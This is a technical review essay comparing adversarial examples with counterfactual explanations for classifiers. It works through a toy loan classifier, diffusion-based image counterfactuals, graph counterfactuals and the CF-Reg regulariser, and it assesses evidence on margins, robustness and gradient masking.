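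A different objection applies to Browne and Swift's criterion, which is whether the features mean anything to people. If this were enough to tell the two kinds of example apart, attackers of loan classifiers could use the methods for counterfactual explanations. Freiesleben points out that Ballet and colleagues developed a separate method, which favors changes to features that experts consider irrelevant to the decision.

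Plausibility does not distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples because, as NAE shows, adversarial examples can be realistic too. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) reject the criterion for this reason in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, citing several studies that produced realistic adversarial examples. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses as its counterfactual the nearest training example whose recorded label differs from the prediction for the original. This is always a real case, so it is as plausible as a counterfactual can be, but it may be far from the original. If the classifier gets that training example wrong, it may also make the same prediction for both.

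Altmeyer and colleagues treat a counterfactual as an adversarial example if it stays within a small distance of the original, and they acknowledge that this differs from Freiesleben's criterion. A computer can measure that distance without anyone labelling the new input, which is an advantage in training. But a small change to the input sometimes rightly changes the decision. In Freiesleben's first version, a bank refuses an applicant aged 17 years and 364 days and would accept the same person three days later. A rule based on size alone could count the slightly older applicant as an adversarial example, even though the bank would be right to accept them.

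There may be no single correct definition. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists requirements for methods that produce counterfactuals and concludes that each compatible subset of these requirements gives a distinct form of counterfactual. The true label still seems best for questions about robustness, because it is the only one of these criteria that shows whether the classifier has made a mistake.

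### Why the same search finds mistakes in images

Although the search ignores the true label, it often ends in a mistake when the input is an image. Freiesleben attributes this to training images covering only a tiny part of the input space. Real images of different classes also tend to be far apart. If an input is very close to a photograph of a panda but the classifier gives it another label, it is therefore unlikely to be a real picture of another animal. It is probably unlike the training data, and the classifier's predictions are unreliable on such inputs.

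Loan forms have fewer features than images, with simpler relations between them, and models of such data are often more reliable away from their training examples. People who search for explanations also favour changing few features and add constraints that keep the result near real cases. Attack methods for images generally lack these safeguards and do not check the true label. Freiesleben describes their success in producing misclassified inputs as more or less accidental.

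The choice of distance measure and constraints depends on the aim of the search. A method for finding explanations may limit the number of features that change, or the number of actions a person must take, since one action, such as changing jobs, can alter several features. It may also hold age fixed, penalise distance from the nearest training example, or allow only counterfactuals that a person could reach through a series of realistic cases. An attacker who wants a change to go unnoticed can use the L2 or L∞ norm to spread it thinly, or use a distance modelled on human vision. The two aims sometimes favour the same measure, since a change to very few pixels is both short to describe and easy to miss.

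An attacker without direct access to a classifier can also train a substitute, find adversarial examples for it, and try them on the original. Freiesleben warns against using a substitute to generate explanations, because they might describe the substitute and mislead the applicant about the bank's own classifier.

### From attack to explanation with a diffusion model

In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie could have avoided faint noise without a diffusion model. Attacks on classifiers that have been through adversarial training produce visible, meaningful changes, but retraining would replace the classifier that needs explaining, and it tends to lower accuracy. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore leave the classifier alone and put a filter, F, in front of it. The filter adds some noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model. The attack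 looks for the image x′ that minimises

$$L\big(F(x'),\,y'\big)+\lambda\,d(x',x)$$

where L is the classifier's loss for the desired label y′. PGD carries out the search, with no perturbation budget. Because the filter strips out fine noise before the classifier receives the image, the attack has to find larger changes that survive, such as a smile.

The filter may also alter details irrelevant to the prediction, such as a person's hairstyle. A second stage finds the regions that changed most, restores the original pixels everywhere else, and has the diffusion model redraw the changed regions to blend in. On a set of celebrity faces, the final images changed the classifier's prediction about smiling or age more than 99% of the time. On three pairs of animals from ImageNet, a much more varied collection of photographs, the rate ranged from 47% to 97%.

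These rates count changes of prediction, whether or not the true label changes. Jeanneret and colleagues then tried some of the changes in real life. Their explanations suggested that the classifier associated frowning with age, so they photographed someone before and after frowning, and the prediction went from young to old. The classifier also labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as "smiling", and red make-up on the cheeks made it more confident. These are only a few photographs, but they are hard to classify by aim or plausibility. The frown is realistic and explains something about the classifier, but it doesn't change the person's true age label, so it belongs with the panda in the table.

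### Paths that follow human perception

Freiesleben doubted that a better measure of distance would keep such mistakes out, but left the question open. Many adversarial images look almost identical to the originals, so any distance that matches human perception should also place the two close together, and the search will still find the adversarial ones.

Zaher and colleagues are more optimistic. They measure the difference between two images by comparing the features that an attack-resistant network computes for them, because such features correspond better to what people see. Their method follows geodesics, the shortest paths on a curved surface, which here consists of the images that a generative model can produce. To explain why a classifier labels a photograph "cat", the method first finds a short path from it to a real photograph of a dog. It then moves the dog end of the path towards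 the cat for as long as the classifier still labels that end "dog".

Zaher and colleagues compared their method with four earlier ones on pictures of animals. Theirs changed the prediction 95% of the time, and the others did so between 92% and 98% of the time. They also scored whether each result lay among real images of the new class, as a robust network represents them. Their method scored 0.74, while the others ranged from −0.48 to 0.05. The methods were therefore about equally good at changing the prediction but differed greatly in how well their results resembled the new class. This supports Freiesleben's emphasis on the true label, although the scores came from a network rather than from human judges, and that network is of the same general type as the one that guided the method.

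The results do not settle the question about distance. Zaher and colleagues say it is critical that their search begins with a path to a real example of the new class, whereas the earlier methods start from the original image and update it. The real dog image at the end of the path may matter as much as the distance measure.

### Borrowing from attacks on graphs

A graph neural network classifies each node of a network, such as a person or a paper, partly by its connections. Counterfactual methods for these classifiers mostly delete connections, while attackers mostly add them. The preference for deletion in counterfactual methods is a little odd, given Byrne's finding, cited by Freiesleben, that people tend to add information when they think up counterfactuals.

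Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a lender that approves applicants who have an income above 5 and more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 but only three connections, so the lender refuses her. Deleting connections wouldn't help, but adding one would get her the loan. Their method, ATEX-CF, uses techniques from attacks to pick promising additions from the enormous number possible, and considers them together with deletions near the node. Its loss has separate terms for changing the prediction, the number of edits, and plausibility.

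Zhang and colleagues want to avoid advising Alice, for example, to connect with a billionaire. Part of their plausibility term penalises the change in each node's number of connections, divided by one more than the number it had before. A new link adds 1/4 to the penalty for a peer who had three connections, but only 1/1000 for a billionaire who had 999. This part of the penalty is therefore smaller for a link to the billionaire, so the rest of the method has to rule that link out.

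ATEX-CF's loss is also the same whether Alice really makes a fourth connection or, as with the invented pets, merely claims one.

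## What a counterfactual teaches depends on its label and direction

Anyone who trains a classifier on changed inputs has to decide what the classifier should learn from each one. For example, a bank could add two invented pets to a refused applicant's form and train the classifier to keep refusing, or it could raise the salary on the form and train the classifier to approve. These two examples affect different weights, and only some examples affect the weights that an attacker would use.

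### Four ways to train on a changed input

Adversarial training keeps the original label. For a linear classifier and an L2 budget ε, the worst permitted change has an exact formula, so the trainer doesn't have to search for it. With labels y of +1 or −1, Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, give the loss on an attacked example as

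$$f\big(-y\,(w\cdot x)+\varepsilon\,\|w\|\big)$$

where w is the list of weights and f is an increasing function. The attack takes ε‖w‖ off the score for the correct answer. Every non-zero weight makes ‖w‖ larger, so training pushes each weight towards zero unless the data give a reason to keep it. This includes the weights on features that never vary in the training data. Adversarial training therefore constrains every direction in which the attacker may move.

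Data augmentation with label-changing counterfactuals adds each edited input to the training set with its new true label. This constrains the classifier along the direction of the edit, because its score has to change sign between the original and the edited input. It also discourages the classifier from using the unedited features, since they appear with both labels. But it gives no information about a feature that has the same value in every example.

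CF-Reg, from Giorgi and colleagues, rewards a larger distance between the original input and the changed one, and gives the changed input no label. In a linear classifier, this distance is the margin, which depends on all the weights.

Counterfactual training, from Altmeyer and colleagues, includes a contrastive term that compares a finished counterfactual with a real example of its target class. Training raises the classifier's score for the real example and lowers it for the counterfactual. If the score is linear, the weights move in the direction from the counterfactual to the real example, so the term constrains the features that make the counterfactual look unlike real data.

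### A loan classifier with three inputs

To see how much these lessons can differ, suppose a bank's classifier uses an applicant's salary, number of pets, and an unused field that is zero on every past form. Salary and number of pets are measured relative to their averages. The training data are one applicant who repaid, (1, 0.2, 0), and one who did not, (−1, −0.2, 0). People with above-average salaries repay and others don't, regardless of the other two features. The classifier approves a loan when its score is positive.

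With the weights (1, 6, 5), the first applicant scores 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 and the second scores −2.2, so both predictions are correct. The weight vector has length √62, or about 7.87, so the margin is 2.2/7.87, or about 0.28.

An editor lowers the first applicant's salary and changes nothing else. The new form, (−1, 0.2, 0), belongs to someone who would not repay, but it scores −1 + 1.2 = 0.2, so the classifier approves it. The opposite edit produces (1, −0.2, 0), the form of someone who would repay but whom the classifier refuses.

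The bank adds both edited forms to the training data with their new labels. High and low numbers of pets now occur equally often with each label, so for any given weight on salary, the loss is lowest when the weight on pets is zero. The weight on the unused field doesn't change, because its gradient is proportional to the field's value, which is zero on all four forms.

Suppose the result is (1, 0, 5). These weights classify all four forms correctly, with scores of 1 or −1. The weight vector has length √26, about 5.10, so the margin is about 0.20. Inventing pets no longer helps any applicant. However, the refused applicant can get the loan by adding 0.04 to her salary and just over 0.19 to the unused field, a smaller change than any that would have worked before. The L∞ margin also falls, from 0.18 to 0.17. The edits have stopped the classifier from relying on a misleading feature but made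 it slightly easier to attack.

The form (−1, 0.2, 0) is also an adversarial example if we start from the other applicant. She can reach it by claiming 0.4 more pets, which changes the original classifier's prediction but not her true label. Adding the form to the training data therefore teaches the classifier the same thing as adversarial training would, but only about pets.

L2 adversarial training on the original two forms tends towards the direction (1, 0.2, 0), which has a margin of √1.04 (about 1.02). Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, prove that when a linear classifier can separate the classes, this kind of training leads to the direction with the largest L2 margin. The proof assumes that the weights start at zero and the budget is smaller than that margin.

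| Training | Weights, or their direction | L2 margin on the original forms | Low salary, many pets: (−1, 0.2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | (1, 6, 5) | 0.28 | Approved, wrongly |
| Edited forms with new labels | (1, 0, 5) | 0.20 | Refused |
| Adversarial training on the original forms | (1, 0.2, 0) | 1.02 | Refused |
| Adversarial training on all four forms | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | Refused |

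The margin of 1.02 is slightly too large. A salary drop of just over 1 turns the first applicant into someone who would not repay, so a classifier whose predictions stay the same under every change of size 1.01 must sometimes be wrong.

The contrastive term would also change the weight on the unused field. The point on the original classifier's boundary nearest to the refused applicant is about (−0.96, 0.01, 0.18). Its unused field is higher than the real approved form's, so training would lower that weight. Training would also slightly raise the weight on pets, because the real approved form has more of them.

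### What would change the result

Training can continue past the weights (1, 0, 5). Further training on the four forms keeps increasing the weight on salary, which makes the unused field matter less by comparison. With the logistic loss, a step size of 1 and no weight on pets, the salary weight reaches 5 after about 150 steps, for a margin of 0.71. It takes about 22,000 steps to reach 10, for a margin of 0.89. Progress slows because the gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident.

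Ordinary training is generally slow to approach the largest-margin direction. Li and colleagues found that ordinary training and adversarial training with a suitable budget both approach it, but after T steps the error falls only as 1/log T for ordinary training, compared with roughly 1/√T for adversarial training. Charles and colleagues show that ordinary gradient descent may need exponentially many steps to reach a margin that adversarial training reaches in polynomially many.

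They also show that fitting adversarial examples is not enough by itself. Suppose that in every round, the trainer adds the latest adversarial examples to the data and picks any linear classifier that fits everything so far. In the worst case, the margin stays small for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of features, because each new example rules out only a few bad directions and others remain. Gradient updates on fresh adversarial examples avoid this problem.

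The starting weight also matters. If the weight on the unused field had started at zero, it would have stayed there, and training on the edited forms would have led to the direction (1, 0, 0). Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, has a similar effect. If it removes 1% per step, the weight of 5 falls to about 1.8 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 460, because the data don't affect it. Adversarial training is closely related to weight decay. Li and colleagues prove that, for budgets above the largest possible margin, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the weights.

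The editor could also vary the unused field without changing the label. A good applicant with −0.5 in that field scores 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 and is misclassified, so training on the example would lower the field's weight. Variations of only 0.1 cause no errors and lower the weight much less. A real classifier may have thousands of such features, and training on random changes to digits barely helped against FGSM when Goodfellow and colleagues tried it. The editor must also avoid consistently raising the field when the label becomes positive, or the field will become a new misleading feature.

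Because the edited forms come in pairs, the trainer could instead use gradient alignment. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, point out that ordinary augmentation shuffles the examples and loses track of which ones are paired. They add a loss equal to one minus the cosine of the angle between the input gradient and the difference within a pair. In the loan example, the gradient is the weights, and the difference lies entirely along salary. The cosine is 0.13 for (1, 6, 5) and 0.20 for (1, 0, 5), and reaches 1 only when the weights on pets and the unused field are both zero. In principle, the pairs contain enough information to close the gap that augmentation leaves, but Teney and colleagues tested for better accuracy on data unlike the training set, not for resistance to attacks.

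Finally, the attacker may not have access to the unused field. If the bank's website rejects any entry there, the classifier with weights (1, 0, 5) has an effective margin of 1, because only the salary, real or invented, can change the decision. So an experiment could show a large gain in robustness when the attacker can edit only a few meaningful features, but no gain when the attacker can edit every input number.

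### Unused directions in real data

Few datasets contain a field that is always zero, but many have directions in which the data barely varies. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) report in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, whose images each consist of 3,072 numbers.

They studied a network with one hidden layer, trained on data that lie entirely within a flat subspace. The first-layer weights in the remaining directions never receive a gradient, just as in the loan example, and so keep their random starting values. If ℓ of the d input directions are unused, and k of the m hidden units are active on an input, then the gradient in the unused directions very probably has length at least

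$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

With half the units active and half the directions unused, this is about 0.35. Even this value is enough for a change that is tiny compared with the image to reverse the prediction, because a typical image has a length of around √d, while the network's score grows much more slowly with d. Melamed and colleagues prove that when there are enough unused directions compared with hidden units, a single direction can reverse the prediction for every input in the subspace, although the size of the change varies.

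They also prove that smaller starting weights and weight decay reduce this gradient. In experiments with three-layer networks, attacks outside the data's subspace needed larger changes when the first layer started with smaller weights, but attacks within the subspace were almost unaffected. Weakness to attacks outside the subspace comes from a lack of data in those directions, while weakness to attacks within it comes from what the network has learned.

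Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured the direction in which ordinary attacks move images relative to the data. They used letters drawn in 1,000 fonts and knew exactly which images the generating process could produce. Of those images, the nearest to an adversarial example was almost always the original letter, so the attack had moved nearly at right angles to the data. Results were similar for handwritten characters, which have many constant background pixels, much like the unused field on the loan form.

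Stutz and colleagues also searched for adversarial examples that stay among realistic images, by changing the latent code of a generative model. They found some, but concluded that these are essentially ordinary generalisation errors, and training on them improved accuracy on new data. For counterfactual regularisation, this suggests that the more plausible a label-changing counterfactual is, the less it can teach a classifier about the directions that ordinary attacks use, because it lies closer to real data. Plausible counterfactuals should then improve accuracy more reliably than they improve robustness.

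The number of directions left over may be very large. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and changed it until a CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. Many images made this way spread across about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. This suggests that a handful of edits per image could cover only a small share of the directions. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where the generated images spread across fewer directions, but this correlation doesn't prove that reducing the number would make a network robust.

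### Causal explanations

The usual argument for counterfactual augmentation is causal. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) uses a linear model in which a hidden common cause affects two features, but only one of them affects the label. Regression gives the other feature no weight if the causal feature is observed perfectly, but gives it some weight if the causal feature is noisy, because the other feature then helps estimate the causal feature's true value.

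For instance, suppose every effect in the model has strength 1 and every source of variation has variance 1. Without measurement noise, the weights on the causal and non-causal features are 1 and 0. With noise of variance 1, they become 0.6 and 0.2, and as the noise grows without limit, they approach 0 and 0.5. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues suggest that an imperfectly trained text representation acts like this noise. A human edit then supplies both versions of the causal feature and leaves the non-causal feature unchanged. This breaks the link between the non-causal feature and the label, so that feature's weight should fall to zero.

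They describe the analysis as speculative, and it explains why accuracy improves on text from new sources. It applies to pets, which vary with the label in the original data, but not to the unused field, which has no link with the label to break.

Counterfactual edits can make even reliable features look misleading if the edits leave those features unchanged. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, by Joshi and He, considers the sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something". An editor can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every edit changes the verb, the number appears equally often with both labels and looks like a misleading feature. Joshi and He prove that such incomplete edits can do worse than no augmentation when the edited features carry too little of the reliable signal. They put the threshold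 at about 77%, though their stated assumptions seem to give 50%. Either way, an editor has to cover a large share of what determines the label.

A causal account of attacks seems to strengthen the case for augmentation. In *CausalAdv*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) treat an image as the product of its content, which determines the label, and its style, which does not. Content and style are generally independent, but they become related once the image is known, because each helps to explain it. A network can therefore use style to predict the label, which an attacker can exploit. Zhang, Gong and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability comes from such spurious correlations.

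If attacks exploit correlations in the training data, edits that break those correlations should help against them. But *CausalAdv* instead trains on attacked images with their original labels, adds a term for style, and notes that this resembles existing adversarial training. The theory also does not cover the unused field, whose weight makes the classifier vulnerable even though no correlation in the data produced it.

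Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show that adversarial training can increase reliance on misleading features. In their linear model, when a classifier uses only the causal features, an attacker with an L1 or L2 limit on the total perturbation can concentrate all of it on those features. Using other features as well forces the attacker to spread the perturbation more thinly. An L∞ limit applies to each feature separately, so the attacker can change every feature by the full amount at once, and the effect appears only when the misleading features are on a larger scale than the causal ones.

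Their tests on image classifiers are consistent with this. When they replaced the backgrounds of photographs with ones from other classes, nine out of ten classifiers trained against L2 attacks lost more accuracy than ordinary classifiers, compared with five out of ten trained against L∞ attacks. In another experiment, they tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green to match groups of classes. Classifiers trained with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate under attack, as long as the test images had the same link. A misleading feature can therefore make a classifier more robust by the usual measure.

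Changing the loan data has a similar effect. Suppose the two applicants' pets are 2 and −2 instead of 0.2 and −0.2. The largest-margin direction is then (1, 2, 0), with a margin of 2.24, but the classifier approves the applicant with a low salary and many pets, (−1, 2, 0), with a score of 3. L2 adversarial training on the original forms would not correct this error, even with a budget small enough to leave every true label unchanged. If the bank also adds the two edited forms with their new labels, the best direction is again (1, 0, 0). The margin falls to 1, the distance at which an applicant's ability to repay changes.

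## The case from margins: pushing counterfactuals further away

L2 adversarial training gave the loan classifier the largest margin that its data allowed. CF-Reg encourages a large margin more directly, by rewarding distance between each training input and its model counterfactual. It is meant to reduce overfitting, where a classifier fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones, but it might also make a classifier harder to attack.

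The nearest model counterfactual to an input lies just across the decision boundary, so its distance from the input is the margin. If an input has a margin of 0.3, an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can change the model's prediction. If training raises the margin to 0.6, no attack within that budget can succeed.

This protection covers every direction, including directions in which the training data never vary. For the loan classifier with weights (1, 6, 5), lowering the weight on the unused field from 5 to 0 would raise the margin from 0.28 to 0.36, so a term that rewards distance should push that weight down. Training on edited forms with new labels left that weight unchanged. CF-Reg also doesn't need the true labels of changed inputs, because it uses only their distance from the originals.

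### Overfitting and close counterfactuals

Giorgi and colleagues argue that an overfitted boundary bends around individual training examples, including noisy ones, and so passes closer to them. They measure this with the ε-valid counterfactual probability, or ε-VCP, which is the chance that a random change r of length at most ε alters the prediction for an input x:

$$p^{\varepsilon}(x)=\Pr_{r}\big[f(x+r)\neq f(x)\big],\qquad \|r\|\le\varepsilon$$

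They estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling. They draw random points within ε of each training input, compute the share that receive a different label, and average these shares over the training set. Giorgi and colleagues drew 100 points per input with ε set to 1.5. The same team's companion paper, *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off* (Veglianti, Silvestri and colleagues, 2025), used 1,000.

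The companion paper also derives an exact formula for linear classifiers. With nine inputs and ε at 1.5, the probability is about 5% for a margin of 0.75 and 38% for a margin of 0.15. As the margin shrinks to zero, the probability approaches 50%, because a flat boundary through the centre of a ball cuts it in half.

The experiments fit the argument. Giorgi and colleagues trained an unregularised network on Water Potability, a dataset of nine measurements used to predict whether water is safe to drink. As the loss on test data rose, the average distance to a counterfactual fell. The average ε-VCP rose with training accuracy, but it rose less in a network trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Veglianti and colleagues found the same pattern on an air quality dataset.

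The link with training accuracy is weaker evidence than the link with test loss, because accuracy also rises early in training, before any overfitting, while a network is still learning to tell the classes apart. Even a useless classifier that gives every input the same label has an ε-VCP of zero. More training can also move the boundary away from the data, as it did for the loan classifier trained on edited forms.

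ε-VCP measures random changes, which is a bigger problem for questions about attacks. Suppose a linear classifier takes 3,072 input values, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, and the boundary is only a tenth of ε away. Roughly one random point in 70 million would cross it, so 1,000 samples would almost certainly find none. An attacker who knows the weights could cross it in one step. An image classifier can therefore have a low ε-VCP and very small margins.

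The average margin can also mislead. Veglianti and colleagues prove that the average ε-VCP of a linear classifier is at least the value it would have if every example had the average margin. They take this to confirm that the average ε-VCP rises as the average margin falls, but a lower bound doesn't guarantee that. With nine input features and ε at 1.5 again, two examples with margins of 0.75 have an average ε-VCP of about 5%. If their margins were 0.1 and 2.9, the average margin would double, but the average ε-VCP would rise to about 21%. An attacker who could move each example by at most 0.5 would fail on both examples in the first case and succeed on one in the second.

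### The loss and the linear approximation

CF-Reg subtracts the average counterfactual distance from the ordinary training loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\Big\{L(\theta)-\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|\delta_i\|\Big\}$$

In this formula, m is the number of training examples, δᵢ is the change that turns example i into its counterfactual, and α sets how much distance counts. Searching for a new counterfactual for every example at every step would be slow, so Giorgi and colleagues use the closed-form solution of Wachter's method for a linear score. They write β for the weight on distance, called λ earlier.

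A neural network's score isn't linear, so they replace it near each example with a straight-line approximation, based on the score f(xᵢ) and its input gradient gᵢ. With a target score s, the distance is then

$$\|\delta_i\|=\frac{|s-f(x_i)|\;\|g_i\|}{\beta+\|g_i\|^2}$$

The trainer can calculate this with one gradient per example and adjust the network's parameters to increase it. Giorgi and colleagues also suggest weighting each example by its ε-VCP, so that examples near the boundary count for more. But they weighted all examples equally in their experiments, so the inputs that are easiest to attack counted no more than the others.

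### The accuracy experiments

Giorgi and colleagues tested CF-Reg on Water Potability, Phoneme (a dataset of speech sounds) and two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. They compared it with no regularisation, with L1 and L2 regularisation, which penalise large weights, and, in the smaller networks, with dropout. The table gives the average test accuracy over five runs from different random starting weights, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. It omits dropout, which never had the highest accuracy.

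| Data and classifier | None | L1 | L2 | CF-Reg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, logistic regression | 66.0 ± 0.4 | 67.3 ± 0.6 | 67.6 ± 0.5 | 69.2 ± 0.4 |
| Water, small network | 67.6 ± 0.4 | 67.9 ± 0.6 | 67.9 ± 0.2 | 68.0 ± 0.5 |
| Phoneme, logistic regression | 81.5 ± 0.2 | 80.4 ± 0.3 | 78.4 ± 1.8 | 81.0 ± 0.6 |
| Phoneme, small network | 86.8 ± 0.3 | 83.7 ± 0.8 | 86.7 ± 0.5 | 87.2 ± 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (two classes), convolutional network | 66.7 ± 2.3 | 62.3 ± 8.5 | 73.5 ± 3.7 | 74.3 ± 5.7 |

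CF-Reg had the highest average in four of the five rows, but most of its leads are small. On CIFAR-10 it beat L2 regularisation by 0.8 points, but its own results had a standard deviation of 5.7 points across runs, so five runs are too few to tell the two methods apart. The accuracies on this task are also low, given that guessing would score about 50% and well-tuned networks of the same type exceed 90% even on all ten classes. A gain over such a weak baseline may not appear in a properly trained network.

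The clearest gain is for logistic regression on the water data. To make this model overfit, Giorgi and colleagues added products and powers of the original measurements until there were more features than training examples. The score is linear in these expanded features, so CF-Reg computes distance as if each one could change on its own. But an attacker who changes the acidity reading also changes its square and every product that contains it. CF-Reg therefore increased a different distance from the one such an attacker would have to cover.

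Training on CIFAR-10 took 1,288 seconds with CF-Reg and 370 seconds with no regularisation. Differentiating the input gradient of a deep network takes a lot of computation, but on the smaller tasks CF-Reg added only 13% to 20% to the training time. The method also needs careful tuning. When different settings were tested for the small network on the water data, accuracy dropped suddenly once α went above 0.1, yet the result in the table for the same model and data used an α of 0.26.

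### Claims about robustness

All these figures measure accuracy on unaltered test data. Giorgi and colleagues did not run any adversarial attacks in the 2025 preprint, although they suggest in their conclusion that regularisation with counterfactuals can improve "model robustness".

The preprint and its companion both cite He, Zhang and Lee (2019) to support the idea that counterfactuals help against attacks. Veglianti and colleagues describe that work as an attempt to make models robust by generating inputs that resemble the original but receive different predictions. But the paper, *Model inversion attacks against collaborative inference*, concerns a different threat, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct a private input from what a network computes about it. Learning to resist small changes to an input wouldn't necessarily protect against that.

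Later accounts of CF-Reg make more modest claims. The version published at KDD 2026, a data-mining conference, is titled *Countering Overfitting with Counterfactual Examples*, and its abstract discusses overfitting but does not mention attacks. In the acceptance announcement, *Our paper titled "Countering Overfitting with Counterfactual Examples" has been accepted*, Veglianti, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) said the method improves generalisation and produces explanations as a by-product of training. In the abstract of the doctoral thesis *Graphs in action*, Giorgi (2026) likewise credits the method with better generalisation and faster retrieval of counterfactuals. The case for robustness therefore rests mainly on the argument about margins, which holds only if the distance in the loss follows the true margin.

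### How the rewarded distance differs from the margin

Take the earlier linear example, in which w = (3, 4) has length 5, the score is 10 and the margin is 2. With a target score of 0 and β = 2, CF-Reg's distance is

$$\frac{10\times 5}{2+25}\approx 1.85$$

The counterfactual falls short of the boundary, as it does for any β above zero. Its score is still 0.74, so the prediction hasn't changed.

Now double both weights. The score becomes 20 and the length of w becomes 10, but every prediction stays the same and so does the margin. CF-Reg's distance rises to 20 × 10/(2 + 100), or about 1.96. For a linear classifier with a target of 0, the rewarded distance is always the margin multiplied by

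$$\frac{\|w\|^2}{\beta+\|w\|^2}$$

Larger weights bring this factor closer to 1, so training can increase the reward without moving the boundary. Weight decay would discourage this, but Giorgi and colleagues did not use it. The possible gain is limited because the rewarded distance cannot exceed the margin of 2.

When the weights are small, the reward can increase while the margin shrinks. On the original two forms, the loan classifier has its largest margin, about 1.02, with the weights (1, 0.2, 0). With β = 2, its rewarded distance is 0.35. Raising the weight on the unused field from 0 to 0.9 increases the rewarded distance to 0.37 but reduces the margin to 0.76. In general, if the score stays fixed, a longer gradient increases the reward until its length reaches √β, even though it brings the boundary closer.

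The β values in the experiments ran from about 1.0 to 2.3, so the turning point was a gradient length between 1.0 and 1.5. In the loan example, ordinary training would soon increase the weight on salary enough to take the classifier past that point. A neural network's input gradient can be short at some inputs and long at others, so CF-Reg may push the boundary away from some inputs and towards others. A smaller β would reduce this problem and bring the calculated point closer to a real counterfactual.

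The distance also has no sign, so CF-Reg rewards distance from the boundary equally whether an input is on the right side or the wrong one. If the example with a score of 10 really belonged to the other class, CF-Reg would still add 1.85 to its total, and it would add more if the classifier became more confident in the mistake.

At least at the published settings, CF-Reg slows the correction of mistakes but does not reverse it. Suppose the ordinary loss is the logistic loss, the target is 0 and the input gradient stays fixed. For each unit by which the wrong score grows, the ordinary loss increases by at least 0.5. The CF-Reg term offsets at most α/(2√β) of that increase, which is 0.19 for the strongest setting in the experiments.

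### When one gradient gives the wrong answer

For a neural network, the straight-line approximation creates another gap between the reward and the margin. Consider a score that depends on two input numbers, a and b:

$$f(a,b)=1-0.5a-50b^2$$

At the point (0, 0), the score is 1 and the gradient is (−0.5, 0). The score reaches zero when b is about 0.14, but the gradient is zero in that direction, so the straight-line approximation misses this crossing and places the boundary at a = 2. With β = 2 and a target of 0, CF-Reg's distance at this point is 0.22. Removing the b² term would increase the true margin to 2 but leave CF-Reg's distance at 0.22.

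This is also a small case of gradient masking. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 who follows the gradient from (0, 0) changes only a, which lowers the score to 0.75 but doesn't change the prediction. More steps don't help if the attack starts at exactly (0, 0), because the gradient with respect to b stays zero. With a random start, b is slightly above or below zero, so following the gradient moves it further from zero and the attack succeeds.

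The gradient here is accurate, unlike the vanishing gradient in Croce and Hein's example, but it applies only very close to one point. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists several warning signs of gradient masking, including one-step attacks that do better than attacks with many steps, random sampling that finds adversarial examples gradient attacks miss, and accuracy that stays above zero even when the attacker can change the input by any amount.

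Training can create misleading gradients of this kind. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) studied adversarial training with FGSM, which needs much less computation than PGD. They found that this training can work well but sometimes fails abruptly, which they call catastrophic overfitting. Robust accuracy against PGD can drop to nearly zero within about one epoch (one pass through the training data), while the network still classifies FGSM examples correctly.

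The name "catastrophic overfitting" is a little misleading, because the collapse also occurs on the training images. The network has overfitted to the weak attack. Veglianti and colleagues cite a remedy for it among general regularisation methods, but a method that reduces ordinary overfitting does not necessarily prevent this collapse.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) traces the collapse to a loss of local linearity. When the gradient at an image points in a very different direction from the gradients nearby, a single step no longer finds the most harmful change. Andriushchenko and Flammarion add a term to the training loss that keeps the gradients at an image and at a random point near it aligned, which prevented the collapse in their experiments.

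CF-Reg similarly relies on one gradient per example. Its loss falls when the straight-line distance grows, whether because the boundary moves away or because the score curves more sharply near the training data. It's unclear whether training with CF-Reg causes this sharper curvature. An experimenter could check by comparing the straight-line distance with the smallest successful change that a strong attack finds, both during and after training.

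### Related methods that researchers attacked

Several methods similar to CF-Reg have been tested against attacks. The simplest penalise the length of the input gradient. A small change in the input can raise the loss by roughly its length times the gradient's, so a short gradient should limit the damage. Drucker and LeCun introduced such a penalty in the early 1990s to improve accuracy on new data, which is also CF-Reg's goal. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks...*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) later tested it against attacks. Networks trained with the penalty resisted FGSM and some other attacks better than ordinary networks. But FGSM relies on the same local gradient that the penalty shrinks, so the improvement against it could be partly due to gradient masking.

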